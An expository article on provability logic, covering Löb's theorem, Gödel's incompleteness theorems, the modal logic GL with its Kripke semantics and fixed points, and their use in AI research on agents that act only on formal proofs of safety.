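# Provability logic as a basis for AI systems reasoning about their own proofs

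## Proofs, truth and the question of a program's soundness

Provability logic is a branch of modal logic, the study of operators such as "necessarily" and "possibly". Its characteristic operator is □, and □A means "A is provable in T", where T is a fixed mathematical theory, usually of arithmetic. Logicians have worked on it since the early 1970s, mainly to find out what theories of arithmetic can prove about their own proofs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, part of its appeal is that provability in a fixed theory has a single, unproblematic meaning, unlike necessity or knowledge. Since 2013, AI safety researchers have also used it to model software agents that act on formal proofs, including proofs about themselves and other programs.

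Provability logic is relevant to AI because a program could be designed to take an action only when it has a mathematical proof that the action is safe. This design looks about as trustworthy as software can get, though the proof is only as good as the theory behind it. A program that builds or relies on other programs will also at some point need grounds for believing that what they prove is true. Whether provability logic can supply those grounds depends on a few distinctions that logicians drew long before anyone applied them to AI.

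### Theories and proofs

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference. A program must be able to check whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step follows a rule. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (Hetzl, 2026) defines a proof of a formula A in a theory T as a finite sequence of formulas ending in A, in which every formula is an axiom of logic, an axiom of T, or the result of applying a rule to earlier formulas. "T proves A" means that such a sequence exists.

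The standard example of a theory is Peano arithmetic (PA). Its language has symbols for zero, the successor function s ("plus one"), addition and multiplication. Two of its axioms, x + 0 = x and x + s(y) = s(x + y), are enough to prove that 1 + 1 = 2, written in PA as s(0) + s(0) = s(s(0)). Substituting s(0) for x and 0 for y in the second axiom gives s(0) + s(0) = s(s(0) + 0). Substituting s(0) for x in the first axiom gives s(0) + 0 = s(0), so s(0) can replace s(0) + 0 in the previous equation, which completes the proof. A program can check each step by comparing strings of symbols.

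A handful of axioms like these make up a weak theory, Robinson arithmetic or Q. Q proves the correct value of every particular sum and product, but not the general law x + y = y + x. Hetzl shows this by constructing an artificial structure in which all of Q's axioms hold but the result of addition depends on the order. PA adds the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and the successor of any number with the property has it too, then every number has it. PA has infinitely many axioms because there is one induction axiom for each formula of the language. Recognising an axiom is still a routine mechanical task, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* notes.

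Checking a proof is much easier than finding out whether one exists. No program can correctly determine for every sentence whether PA proves it, and Hetzl derives the same limit even for Q. A program can generate all of PA's proofs one after another until it finds one for a given sentence, but if the sentence has no proof, the program may run forever.

### Truth, and two kinds of claim about programs

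An arithmetical sentence is true if it holds in the standard model of arithmetic, which is the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, and so on, with their usual addition and multiplication. This definition does not mention axioms or proofs, so a theory could in principle fail to prove a true sentence or prove a false one. PA's axioms also hold in nonstandard models, which contain all the natural numbers followed by extra "infinite" elements. A true sentence that fails in one of these models has no proof in PA.

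Claims about software can be expressed as claims about numbers by using numbers to encode a computation's inputs and steps. For example, "this search eventually halts" means "there is a number n such that the search has halted after n steps", and a program can check any given n by running the search for n steps. Logicians call a sentence of this form, "some number passes this mechanical check", a Σ1 sentence. The claim "this controller never enters state X" means "for every number n, the controller is not in state X after n steps". This is a Π1 sentence, which has the form "every number passes this mechanical check". If the controller reads sensors, n can also encode a finite sequence of readings, and the sentence is still Π1.

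If a search halts, running it long enough will confirm that it does, and writing out the run step by step gives a proof. This is why even Q proves every true Σ1 sentence. Running the controller, however, can only refute the claim that it never visits state X. Even after a million steps without a visit, the claim remains open. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, gives an example from the digits of π: perhaps the decimal expansion never contains 100 consecutive 9s. Anyone can verify this for the first n digits, for any n, yet there may be no uniform reason why it holds for all n. A controller could likewise be safe without there being any proof of its safety.

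The halting problem also shows that any theory with mechanically checkable proofs must leave some true arithmetical sentences unproved or prove some false ones. If a theory proved every true sentence and no false one, a program could decide whether any other program halts by listing the theory's proofs until it found a proof that the program halts or a proof that it never halts. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this for every program. Unproved truths make a proof-seeking program overcautious, and a false theorem could make it dangerous.

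### Consistent, Σ1-sound, sound

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so an inconsistent theory proves that every action is safe and is useless as a filter for actions. The arithmetical sentence Con(T) expresses the consistency of T. It is a Π1 sentence, since it amounts to "no number encodes a proof in T of 0 = 1".

A consistent theory can still prove false statements. The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* includes an exercise on the theory formed by adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA. The axiom is false, but the enlarged theory is consistent. If it were inconsistent, PA would refute the axiom and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent theory at least as strong as PA. The enlarged theory proves that a program searching through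 all PA proofs for a proof of 0 = 1 will halt, although the program runs forever.

A theory is Σ1-sound if all the Σ1 sentences it proves are true. The theory with the false axiom lacks this property, which a theory needs for its theorems of the form "this program halts" to be reliable. For Π1 safety claims, such as "this controller never enters state X", consistency is enough to guarantee truth, provided the theory T includes Q. If T proved such a claim falsely, the controller would enter state X at some step, and T would also prove this, by a proof that follows the run up to that step. T would then be inconsistent. The Π1 safety claims proved by the theory with the false axiom are therefore true, since that theory is consistent.

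A theory is sound if everything it proves is true, whatever its form. Σ1-soundness is also weaker than soundness, as a second contrived theory shows. This theory is PA with the added axiom "some program runs forever although PA proves that it halts", which is equivalent to denying that PA is Σ1-sound. The axiom is also false, so the enlarged theory is unsound, but all its Σ1 theorems are true. If it proved a false Σ1 sentence S, then PA plus the true axiom "not S" would prove that PA is Σ1-sound. It would therefore prove that if adding "not S" to PA led to a contradiction, PA would prove S and S would be true, contradicting "not S". PA plus "not S" would thus prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem again rules out.

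PA is the usual example of a sound theory. Its axioms are true of the natural numbers, and its rules lead only from truths to truths. Hardly anyone doubts this argument, but it is an argument about PA made in ordinary mathematics, and it uses the notion of truth in the standard model. Whether someone reasoning only inside PA could give it is a separate question.

### A program that acts only on proofs

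Weaver describes an intelligent machine that reasons within a formal theory and has a licence to perform a certain action once it has verified a certain sentence. The running example is a slightly more concrete version, in which a program P controls a piece of equipment. For an action *a* there is a sentence Safe(*a*) in the language of T, such as "after *a*, the controller never enters state X". P works through the proofs in T one by one. It does nothing until it reaches a proof of Safe(*a*), and then it performs *a*.

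If Safe(*a*) is true but T does not prove it, P never acts, and the cost is a missed opportunity. If T proves Safe(*a*) and the sentence is false, P does harm while following its rule to the letter. (A third thing can go wrong, which is that Safe(*a*) is true as arithmetic and describes the equipment badly. No property of T protects against that.)

P, or the people who run it, might rely on three claims. The first is that a particular sequence of formulas is a correct proof of Safe(*a*) in T. P can check this line by line in a finite calculation, without assuming anything about T in general.

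Another is that Safe(*a*) is provable in T. This is a Σ1 sentence, "some number encodes a proof", and P could have good grounds for it without having the proof. In one of Weaver's cases, the machine builds an assistant that reasons in the same theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved Safe(*a*). The machine then has every reason to accept that a proof exists, but it needs Safe(*a*) itself before it may act, and "a proof of Safe(*a*) exists" is a different sentence. It therefore has to fetch the assistant's proof and check every line, even though it can be certain in advance that the proof will pass.

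The claim that everything T proves is true would close the gap. It covers all the proofs in T, including those nobody has found. Alfred Tarski showed that no formula in PA's language defines truth for all sentences of that language. Weaver, like most logicians, therefore writes soundness as a scheme, an infinite list of sentences with one entry for each sentence A: "if A is provable in T, then A". Sentences and schemes of this sort are called reflection principles. With the entry for Safe(*a*), P could go straight from the assistant's report to the action. Löb's theorem (1955) severely limits which of these entries T can prove.

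The question is whether a logic of provability can support the claim that a program's proofs are sound. *The Unprovability of Consistency* points out that a proof in T of T's own soundness would carry little weight, even if T could provide one. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency, so a theory's proof of its own soundness doesn't distinguish reliable theories from inconsistent ones. Someone who doubts P's proofs has just as much reason to doubt P's proof that P is sound.

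### Where the question came from

In the early 1920s David Hilbert proposed to formalise all of mathematics and then prove the resulting theory consistent by elementary reasoning about finite strings of symbols. Kurt Gödel's two incompleteness theorems, published in 1931, ended that programme in its original form. Gödel constructed an arithmetical sentence that is provably equivalent to the statement that it is unprovable. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that expresses its own provability is provable or left undecided by the theory. Georg Kreisel discussed the problem the following year without settling it for the formula Henkin had in mind. *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (Löb, 1955) settled it by proving a more general theorem, which a referee had suggested publishing in place of the special case. *The Henkin Sentence*, a later historical study, traces the development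 of provability logic back to this exchange.

The theorem entered AI research through work on self-modification. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) modelled agents that approve the construction of successors very similar to themselves. They refined the work at two workshops of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and found that in the most straightforward formalism, an agent has difficulty trusting a successor that uses the same theory. They called this the Löbian obstacle. Weaver's paper followed in December 2013, after another MIRI workshop. Research continues, though it has moved some way from pure proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when an agent preserves its own properties over time, using agents that maximise expected utility instead of agents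 that must prove their actions meet a criterion.

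## How a theory describes its own proofs, and Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem concerns sentences of the form "if A is provable in T, then A". T can prove such a sentence only if T's language can express it, and the language of PA has symbols only for arithmetic. Gödel solved this problem in 1931 by treating formulas and proofs as numbers.

### Sentences and proofs as numbers

Any mechanical way of turning strings of symbols into numbers will do. If "0" has the code 11, "+" has 15 and "=" has 16, the sentence 0 + 0 = 0 becomes 1115111611. A proof is a list of formulas, so with 99 as a separator between lines it also becomes a single number. Operations on strings become arithmetic. For example, appending a string with a ten-digit code n to a string with code m means multiplying m by 10¹⁰ and adding n. PA has no symbol for powers, but it can define them from addition and multiplication, and then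 define "n codes a formula", "n codes an axiom" and so on. Gödel worked through 45 definitions of this kind before he reached provability.

The formula Proof(n, m) expresses that n codes a proof in the theory T of the sentence with code m. For any two given numbers, a program can decide whether this holds by decoding n and checking the result line by line. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains that if T includes the arithmetic theory Q, then T proves Proof(n, m) when n codes a proof of the sentence, and proves the negation when it doesn't.

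The provability predicate Prov(m) is the formula "there is a number n such that Proof(n, m)", and □A abbreviates Prov applied to the code of A. The notation is slightly misleading, because □A contains only a numeral for A's code, not A itself. A and □A are different arithmetical sentences, and one can be true while the other is false. *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, an informal introduction, also distinguishes a proof of A from a proof that A is provable, which is a proof of □A.

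The program P performs an action *a* once its search finds a proof of Safe(*a*), so if P has unlimited time and nothing interrupts it, □Safe(*a*) is true exactly when P performs *a*. The theory P reasons in can express provability, so it can also describe what P will do. MIRI's *New report* (2015) says that so much of the institute's research cites Löb's theorem (1955) because the theorem illustrates the self-reference that arises "when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe".

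### Sentences that refer to themselves

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to its own provability. A sentence can't contain the numeral for its own code, because in the usual coding schemes the numeral would be longer than the sentence. The diagonal lemma instead provides, for every formula F(x) with one free variable, a sentence D such that T proves D ↔ F(⌜D⌝), where ↔ means "is equivalent to" and ⌜D⌝ is the numeral for D's code.

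The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* builds D using substitution. Let sub(m, n) be the code of the sentence obtained by replacing x with the numeral for n in the formula with code m. This is a mechanical operation on strings, so T can express it and calculate its values. If m and n are the same number, the formula has its own code substituted into it. Let C(x) be the formula "sub(x, x) has the property F", and let k be its code. Let D be the sentence C(k), which is "sub(k, k) has the property F".

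sub(k, k) is the code of the sentence obtained by putting k in place of x in the formula with code k. That formula is C(x), so the sentence is C(k), which is D. So D is true exactly when its own code has the property F. T can prove this equivalence because the proof only requires calculating sub(k, k).

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) credits the lemma to Rudolf Carnap, who published it in 1934. *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* (LaVictoire, 2015) presents it together with quines, which are programs that use a closely related trick to print their own source code. If F is "x is not the code of a provable sentence", the lemma yields Gödel's sentence G, for which T proves G ↔ not □G.

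### The derivability conditions

The proof of Löb's theorem uses only three facts about the box. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays gave a complicated version of them in a 1939 textbook. Löb listed five conditions in his paper, and *The Henkin Sentence* points out that three are enough. With → for "if … then", they are:

- Necessitation: if T proves A, then T proves □A.
- Distribution: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
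- Internal necessitation: T proves □A → □□A.

Necessitation holds because any proof of A has a code n. T can prove by calculation that n codes a proof of A, and therefore that A has a proof. So if P's search finds a proof, T also proves that the search succeeds.

For Distribution, take a proof of A → B and a proof of A, put one after the other, and add B as the last line. T can prove that this always works. If one assistant reports a proof of A → B and another reports a proof of A, P can therefore conclude that B is provable without having seen either proof. (Whether it can conclude B is a different matter.)

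Internal necessitation is harder because the argument for Necessitation has to be carried out inside T, for proofs in general rather than for one already written down. According to the textbook, this takes about a dozen pages of tedious detail and needs more than the axioms of Q. Löb's own derivation shows where the condition comes from. If a calculation gives the result f(x) = 0, T can prove that it does, and T can also prove this general fact about itself. So for any sentence S of the form "some x has f(x) = 0", T proves S → □S. □A also has this form, since it asserts that some number passes a check. P can therefore reason, before its search has found anything, that if a proof of A exists, then there is also a proof that it exists.

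T proves A → □A when A is a Σ1 sentence, as Löb's derivation shows, but Necessitation does not give this implication for every A. If A is the sentence "the controller is safe", A may be true although no proof of it exists, and then □A is false and the implication fails.

If T proved A → □A for every sentence A, it would prove its own inconsistency. When A is G, T would prove G → □G, but by the construction of G it also proves G → ¬□G, so T would refute G. Since ¬G is equivalent to □G, T would also prove □G. By Necessitation, T would prove □¬G, and by Distribution it would then prove that T proves a contradiction. If T is consistent, this theorem is a false Σ1 sentence.

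This is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy restricts Necessitation to derivations without assumptions. Supposing A and deriving consequences from it doesn't prove A. If Necessitation applied under the supposition, it would give □A, and discharging the supposition would then give A → □A. P may add "Safe(*a*) is provable" to its theorems after it has proved Safe(*a*), but not while it is only supposing that *a* is safe.

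### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem applies to PA and to every theory that extends it with mechanically recognisable axioms:

If T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

The idea behind the proof is easier to see in a paradox that Löb added at his referee's suggestion. Let A be any sentence, and let B be the sentence "if this sentence is ...". Suppose B is true. Then the conditional that B expresses holds, and its antecedent holds too, so A is true. Thus if B is true, then so is A. That is what B states, so B is true, and therefore A is true. The argument works for every A and doesn't use negation.

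PA avoids the paradox because its language can't define truth. But it can define provability, so the diagonal lemma gives a sentence B that is equivalent to "if B is provable, then A". To repeat the argument with this B, T has to get from "A is provable" to A at one point, and the theorem's hypothesis allows that step. Each line below is a theorem of T.

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
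| 1 | B ↔ (□B → A) | diagonal lemma, for the formula Prov(x) → A |
| 2 | B → (□B → A) | one half of line 1 |
| 3 | □(B → (□B → A)) | line 2, Necessitation |
| 4 | □B → □(□B → A) | line 3, Distribution |
| 5 | □B → (□□B → □A) | line 4, Distribution |
| 6 | □B → □□B | Internal necessitation |
| 7 | □B → □A | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □A → A | hypothesis of the theorem |
| 9 | □B → A | lines 7 and 8 |
| 10 | B | line 9 and the other half of line 1 |
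| 11 | □B | line 10, Necessitation |
| 12 | A | lines 9 and 11 |

Lines 1 to 7 hold for any A, and line 8 is the first that depends on the choice of A. Given a written-out proof of □A → A, a program could follow the table to write out a proof of A.

Necessitation applies only to theorems of T. Line 11 can apply it to B because line 10 rests only on theorems, including line 8, which is a theorem by hypothesis. If □A → A were merely true or merely assumed, the derivation would stop at line 10. So Löb's theorem doesn't imply that T proves (□A → A) → A in general. T does prove □(□A → A) → □A, which is the characteristic axiom of provability logic.

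The converse of Löb's theorem is trivial. If T proves A, then it proves "if □A, then A", just as it proves "if B, then A" for any sentence B. Together with Löb's theorem, this means that T proves "if □A, then A" for exactly those sentences A that it proves. This is surprising because anyone who trusts PA would accept all these conditionals at once, without first asking which sentences PA proves. They are all true, since PA is sound. When A has no proof, the conditional is true simply because □A is false, but T can't prove that □A is false.

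For P, the conditional □Safe(*a*) → Safe(*a*) amounts to "if P performs *a*, then *a* is safe". This is about the least anyone would want to establish before switching P on. By Löb's theorem, T proves the conditional only if T proves Safe(*a*), in which case P will perform *a*. So if P will never perform *a*, T can't prove that *a* is safe if P performs it. The conditional is also no shortcut around the assistant's proof of Safe(*a*), because any proof of the conditional in T can be turned into a proof of Safe(*a*).

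### Consistency

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where A is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Since T refutes 0 = 1, the conditional "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" is equivalent in T to "0 = 1 is not provable", which is Con(T). If T proves Con(T), it also proves the conditional, so by Löb's theorem it proves 0 = 1. Therefore, a consistent T doesn't prove Con(T).

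Gödel reached this result by a different argument, which he outlined at the end of his 1931 paper. If T proved G, it would prove □G by Necessitation, and it would also prove not □G, because T proves that G is equivalent to not □G. A consistent T therefore doesn't prove G. PA can carry out this argument about itself, so it proves "if PA is consistent, then G is not provable", which is equivalent to "if PA is consistent, then G". If PA also proved its own consistency, it would prove G and would therefore be inconsistent.

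A consistent T can't prove that a contradiction is unprovable, and the same holds for every other sentence. Suppose T proved ¬□A, which says that A is not provable. T would then also prove □A → A, since a conditional with a false antecedent is true. By Löb's theorem T would prove A, and by Necessitation it would prove □A. T would then prove both □A and ¬□A, so it would be inconsistent.

If an action *b* is so obviously dangerous that T proves Safe(*b*) to be false, then P will never perform *b*, provided T is consistent. But T can't prove this, because that would amount to proving that Safe(*b*) has no proof. For any fixed number *n*, T can prove only that none of the first *n* proofs is a proof of Safe(*b*). People who accept that T is consistent can reason outside T to conclude that P will never perform *b*, and Gödel's theorem doesn't rule this out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy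 stresses that the theorem concerns derivability in T and leaves open whether there is a conclusive argument for T's consistency elsewhere.

### Henkin's question

Henkin had asked about a sentence H that expresses its own provability, so that T proves H ↔ □H. One direction of this equivalence, □H → H, is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, so T proves H, and H is true. The same holds for every sentence that T proves equivalent to its own provability, however it was constructed. This may be surprising, since G is true but unprovable and nothing in the equivalence seems to get a proof started.

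Henkin asked only whether H is provable or independent. *The Henkin Sentence* suggests that he had already ruled out T refuting H. If T refuted H, it would prove that H is unprovable, and so prove its own consistency.

Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on which formula expresses provability. He accepted any formula P(x) such that T proves P(n) exactly when n is the code of a theorem of T. Henkin gave a simple example in which a sentence that expresses its own provability in this sense is refutable. It uses a name t for the code of the sentence "t ≠ t and Prov(t)", and defines Prov*(x) as the formula "x ≠ t and Prov(x)". Prov* meets Kreisel's condition if Prov does, because the only sentence it excludes has no proof. The sentence Prov*(t) has the code t, so it expresses its own provability in Kreisel's sense, but T refutes it because T proves t = t.

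In a 1954 review of Kreisel's paper, Henkin objected that such formulas express a different proposition from "x is provable", even if they apply to the same sentences. Löb's conditions made it possible to settle the matter without a theory of what formulas express. Prov* violates Distribution, so Löb's theorem doesn't cover it. Some formulas that have nothing to do with proofs, such as "x = x", also satisfy all three conditions. This is harmless, because □A is then always true and □A → A is equivalent to A.

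The choice of formula matters when a program reasons about its own proof search, because two formulas can agree on which sentences are provable and still differ in what T can prove about them. For example, J. Barkley Rosser's predicate counts a proof of A only if no smaller number codes a proof of not-A. If T is consistent, this condition doesn't change which sentences count as provable, but it lets T prove that 0 = 1 is not provable in Rosser's sense. That theorem is no evidence that T is consistent, because Rosser's definition ignores any proof of 0 = 1 that has a larger code than the short proof of its negation. T only has to check the smaller codes.

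### What self-assurance about a conjecture would do

Critch illustrates the theorem with the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved when he wrote. Suppose it is false and nobody knows. It still seems safe to claim that *if* PA proves the hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true, since we can claim this without deciding whether it is true or provable. But if PA proved that claim, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove the Riemann hypothesis, which we supposed to be false. PA would then be inconsistent, because the hypothesis has an equivalent Π1 form, and a theory as strong as PA that proves a false Π1 sentence is inconsistent.

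If the hypothesis is true, nothing false follows, but the situation is almost as strange, because a general statement of confidence in PA would have produced a proof of a famous conjecture without any work on the conjecture itself.

One could instead add the assurance to PA as an axiom. If the box in the axiom still means provability in PA, the enlarged theory is sound as long as PA is, but the axiom covers only PA's proofs, not those that use the axiom itself. Using the diagonal lemma, one can also write an axiom whose box means provability in the enlarged theory, including the new axiom. By Löb's theorem, that theory proves the Riemann hypothesis whether or not the hypothesis is true. If an axiom scheme gives the same assurance for every sentence, the theory also proves 0 = 1 and is therefore inconsistent.

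P's designers could make the same mistake about a single action. Suppose they want P to trust its own results about *a*, so they add the axiom "if this theory, including this axiom, proves Safe(*a*), then Safe(*a*)". The axiom contains no information about the equipment, but the theory can now prove Safe(*a*) by the twelve lines above, and P performs *a*.

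## The modal logic of provability and its possible worlds

The twelve-line proof of Löb's theorem does not depend on the content of the sentence A. Provability logic isolates this kind of argument. Its language contains only letters such as p and q, the propositional connectives, ⊥ for a contradiction, ⊤ for a trivial truth, and □, with no numbers, codes or quantifiers. A letter can stand for any arithmetical sentence, so □p → p is a pattern, and P's conditional □Safe(*a*) → Safe(*a*) is one instance of it. The consistency statement Con(T) becomes ¬□⊥. The language is sparse, but a program can always decide whether a formula follows from the laws of provability, whereas no program can always decide whether a sentence is a theorem of PA.

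### Axioms and rules

The standard system is GL, short for Gödel–Löb logic. Its axioms are:

- every propositional tautology
- Distribution: □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- Löb's axiom: □(□A → A) → □A

The modal logic of provability has two rules. Modus ponens lets us infer B from A and A → B. Necessitation lets us infer □A when A is a theorem, but not when A is merely an assumption.

Löb's axiom is a statement inside T of Löb's theorem, which says that if T proves □A → A, then T proves A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the modal formula first appeared in a 1963 paper by Smiley on the logical basis of ethics, which didn't consider arithmetic.

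PA proves every instance of these axioms, and both rules lead from theorems of PA to theorems of PA. Whatever GL proves is therefore provable in PA, whichever arithmetical sentences replace the letters. (Robert Solovay proved the converse in 1976, so GL omits no law of this kind that PA can prove.)

Internal necessitation, □A → □□A, is missing from the list because it can be derived from the rest by applying Löb's axiom to A ∧ □A instead of A.

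| Line | GL proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □(A ∧ □A) → □A | A ∧ □A implies A; Necessitation, Distribution |
| 2 | A → (□(A ∧ □A) → (A ∧ □A)) | line 1 and propositional logic |
| 3 | □A → □(□(A ∧ □A) → (A ∧ □A)) | line 2, Necessitation, Distribution |
| 4 | □(□(A ∧ □A) → (A ∧ □A)) → □(A ∧ □A) | Löb's axiom for A ∧ □A |
| 5 | □A → □(A ∧ □A) | lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | □(A ∧ □A) → □□A | A ∧ □A implies □A; Necessitation, Distribution |
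| 7 | □A → □□A | lines 5 and 6 |

Deriving □A → □□A from Löb's axiom doesn't avoid the dozen pages of arithmetic behind Internal necessitation, since the usual proof that PA satisfies Löb's axiom relies on them. In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) call the derivation "a tedious puzzle". They instead added □A → □□A as an axiom when they formalised GL in the proof assistant Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language.

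### Worlds and arrows

Derivations like this one are hard to find, even for a computer. For *Mechanising Gödel-Löb provability logic in HOL Light*, Maggesi and Perini Brogi (2022) had to prove about 120 lemmas inside the calculus. They worked in HOL Light, another proof assistant, and its automated tools didn't help with some of the lemmas. Failing to find a derivation also doesn't show that none exists. For both reasons, logicians usually work with diagrams.

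A diagram, or Kripke model, consists of points called worlds, arrows between some of them, and a choice of the worlds at which each letter is true. These worlds are a technical device, not ways things might have been. At each world the connectives follow the ordinary truth tables. The formula □A holds at a world when A holds at every world it points to. If a world points to nothing, every formula □A holds there, including □⊥, because there is no world at which A could fail.

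Löb's axiom, and with it all of GL, holds at every world of a diagram, for every choice of where the letters are true, if and only if the diagram meets two conditions. The first is that the arrows are transitive, meaning that if w points to x and x points to y, then w also points to y. The second is that there is no infinite ascending chain, in which each world points to the next forever. Maggesi and Perini Brogi have a machine-checked proof of this equivalence.

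To see that the conditions are sufficient, suppose that □(□A → A) holds at w but □A doesn't. Then w points to a world where A is false. From there, follow an arrow to another world where A is false, and repeat for as long as possible. Since no chain is infinite, this ends at a world x where A is false, but A is true at every world x points to. So □A holds at x. By transitivity, w points to x, so □A → A also holds at x. Then A is true at x, which is a contradiction.

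The conditions are also necessary. If a diagram has an infinite chain, let p be false on the chain and true everywhere else. Each world on the chain points to the next, where p is false, so □p is false on the whole chain. The formula □p → p is then true at every world, and so is □(□p → p), so Löb's axiom fails on the chain. If w points to x and x points to y but w doesn't point to y, then making p false at x and y and true elsewhere makes Löb's axiom fail at w.

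No world can have an arrow to itself, because following that arrow repeatedly would give an infinite chain. At such a world, □A → A would be true for every A, since □A requires A to hold at every world the arrows lead to, including the world itself. Logics of knowledge usually take □A → A as an axiom, because whatever someone knows is true, but in GL it would conflict with Löb's axiom. In finite diagrams, transitivity and the absence of self-arrows are enough to rule out infinite chains, since by transitivity any longer loop would produce a self-arrow.

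### Countermodels

Every theorem of GL holds at every world of every diagram that meets the two conditions, because the axioms do and both rules preserve this property. So if a formula is false at even one such world, GL doesn't prove it.

A model can have a single world with no arrows, where p is false. The formula □p is true there because the world points to no others. This makes □p → p false, so it isn't a theorem of GL.

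□⊥ is true at a world with no outgoing arrows, so such a world represents the assumption that T is inconsistent. Under that assumption T proves everything, so □p is true whatever p is. PA can't rule this case out for itself, though someone who accepts that PA is consistent will dismiss it.

Assuming that T is consistent doesn't make □p → p provable in GL. Let w point to one world without arrows, and let p be false at w and true at the other world. Then ¬□⊥ and □p are both true at w, but p is false, so GL doesn't prove ¬□⊥ → (□p → p). This reflects the difference between consistency and soundness. Consistency is enough to ensure that any Π1 sentence T proves is true, but GL can't express this because a letter can stand for any sentence, and the language has no way to restrict it to Π1 sentences.

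The same two worlds refute p → □p if p is true at w and false at the world w points to. The formula □p ∨ □¬p, which would mean that T decides every sentence, is false at w if w points to one world where p is true and another where p is false.

### From diagrams back to proofs

In 1971 Krister Segerberg proved the converse, that a formula is a theorem of GL if it holds at every world of every diagram of this kind. He did not know that GL had anything to do with arithmetic. Dick de Jongh and Saul Kripke proved the same result independently. Checking finite diagrams is enough, which is important for decidability.

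Maggesi and Perini Brogi build the finite diagram for a formula A that GL doesn't prove. Each world is a consistent list of formulas that contains, for every part of A, either that part or its negation. World w points to x if, for each boxed formula □B on w's list, both □B and B are on x's list, and x's list also contains a boxed formula whose negation is on w's list. Each arrow therefore leads to a list with more boxed formulas, and since A has finitely many parts, every chain of arrows ends. An atomic letter is true at the worlds whose lists contain it.

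It remains to show that every part of A is true at exactly the worlds whose lists contain it. The difficult case is when the list at w contains ¬□B, since w must then point to a world where B is false. Löb's axiom makes it consistent to put both ¬B and □B on that world's list, and including □B ensures that w can point to it. Since GL doesn't prove A, some consistent list contains ¬A, so A is false at the world with that list.

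Completeness makes some theorems much easier to establish. For example, GL proves □¬□A → □B for all A and B, which is the modal form of the earlier result that a consistent T can't prove any sentence to be unprovable. If a world w has outgoing arrows, following them leads to a world without any, and by transitivity w points to that world directly. □A is true there, so □¬□A is false at w. If w has no outgoing arrows, □B is true at w. The implication therefore holds at every world.

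### Formulas without letters, rank by rank

Formulas without letters, such as ¬□⊥, can be evaluated even more simply, using only the rank of each world. The rank of a world is the length of the longest chain of arrows that starts there, so a world with no outgoing arrows has rank 0. A world of rank n points to worlds of every lower rank and to no others, so a formula without letters has the same truth value at all worlds of the same rank. For such a formula A, □A is true at rank n exactly when A is true at every rank below n.

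This gives the following table, in which T stands for true and F for false.

| Formula | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | T | F | F | F |
| ¬□⊥ | F | T | T | T |
| □¬□⊥ | T | F | F | F |
| □¬□⊥ → □⊥ | T | T | T | T |
| □□⊥ | T | T | F | F |
| ¬□⊥ → ¬□□⊥ | T | F | T | T |

The fourth formula, "if T proves its own consistency, then T is inconsistent", is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem stated inside T. It is true at every rank, so GL proves it. The last formula means "if T is consistent, then T doesn't prove that it is inconsistent". GL doesn't prove it, because it is false at rank 1. It is still true of PA, because PA is sound.

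The table needs only a few columns. Once □A is false at some rank, it is false at every higher rank, because worlds of higher rank point to the same lower ranks and more. Each boxed part of a formula can therefore change its value only once, and if none changes between one rank and the next, none will change later. So a formula with k boxes reaches its final value by rank k.

### The fixed point theorem

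The diagonal lemma produces self-referential sentences as equivalences, such as G ↔ ¬□G for Gödel's sentence and H ↔ □H for Henkin's. In the modal language these become equations with an unknown, p ↔ ¬□p and p ↔ □p. The fixed point theorem states that an equation p ↔ A(p) has a solution whenever every p in A(p) stands under a box. The solution is a formula B that doesn't contain p, has no letters other than those in A(p), and satisfies

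GL proves B ↔ A(B).

Any two solutions are provably equivalent in GL. De Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved the theorem independently in the mid-1970s. *Lewis and Brouwer meet Strong Löb* (2024) dates de Jongh's unpublished proofs to 1974. Sambin's proof only manipulates formulas, and it gives a procedure for calculating the solution, as Kurahashi and Okawa note in *Effectively constructible fixed points in Sacchetti's modal logics of provability* (2018).

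The ranks show why the box is needed. If every p stands under a box, the value of A(p) at rank n depends only on the values of p at lower ranks, so at rank 0 it doesn't depend on p at all. The equation therefore fixes the value of p at rank 0, then at rank 1, and so on. Without the box, an equation can have no solution, as with p ↔ ¬p, or more than one, as with p ↔ p, which every formula solves.

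The reference article *fixed point theorem of provability logic* works out Gödel's sentence by this method. At rank 0, □p is true, so ¬□p is false and p must be false. At rank 1, □p is false because p is false at rank 0, so p is true. The same holds at every higher rank. The formula ¬□⊥ has exactly these values, so it is the solution. Two other equations work the same way:

| Equation | Meaning of p | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Solution |
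|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p ↔ ¬□p | "p is not provable" | F | T | T | ¬□⊥ |
| p ↔ □p | "p is provable" | T | T | T | ⊤ |
| p ↔ □¬p | "p is refutable" | T | F | F | □⊥ |

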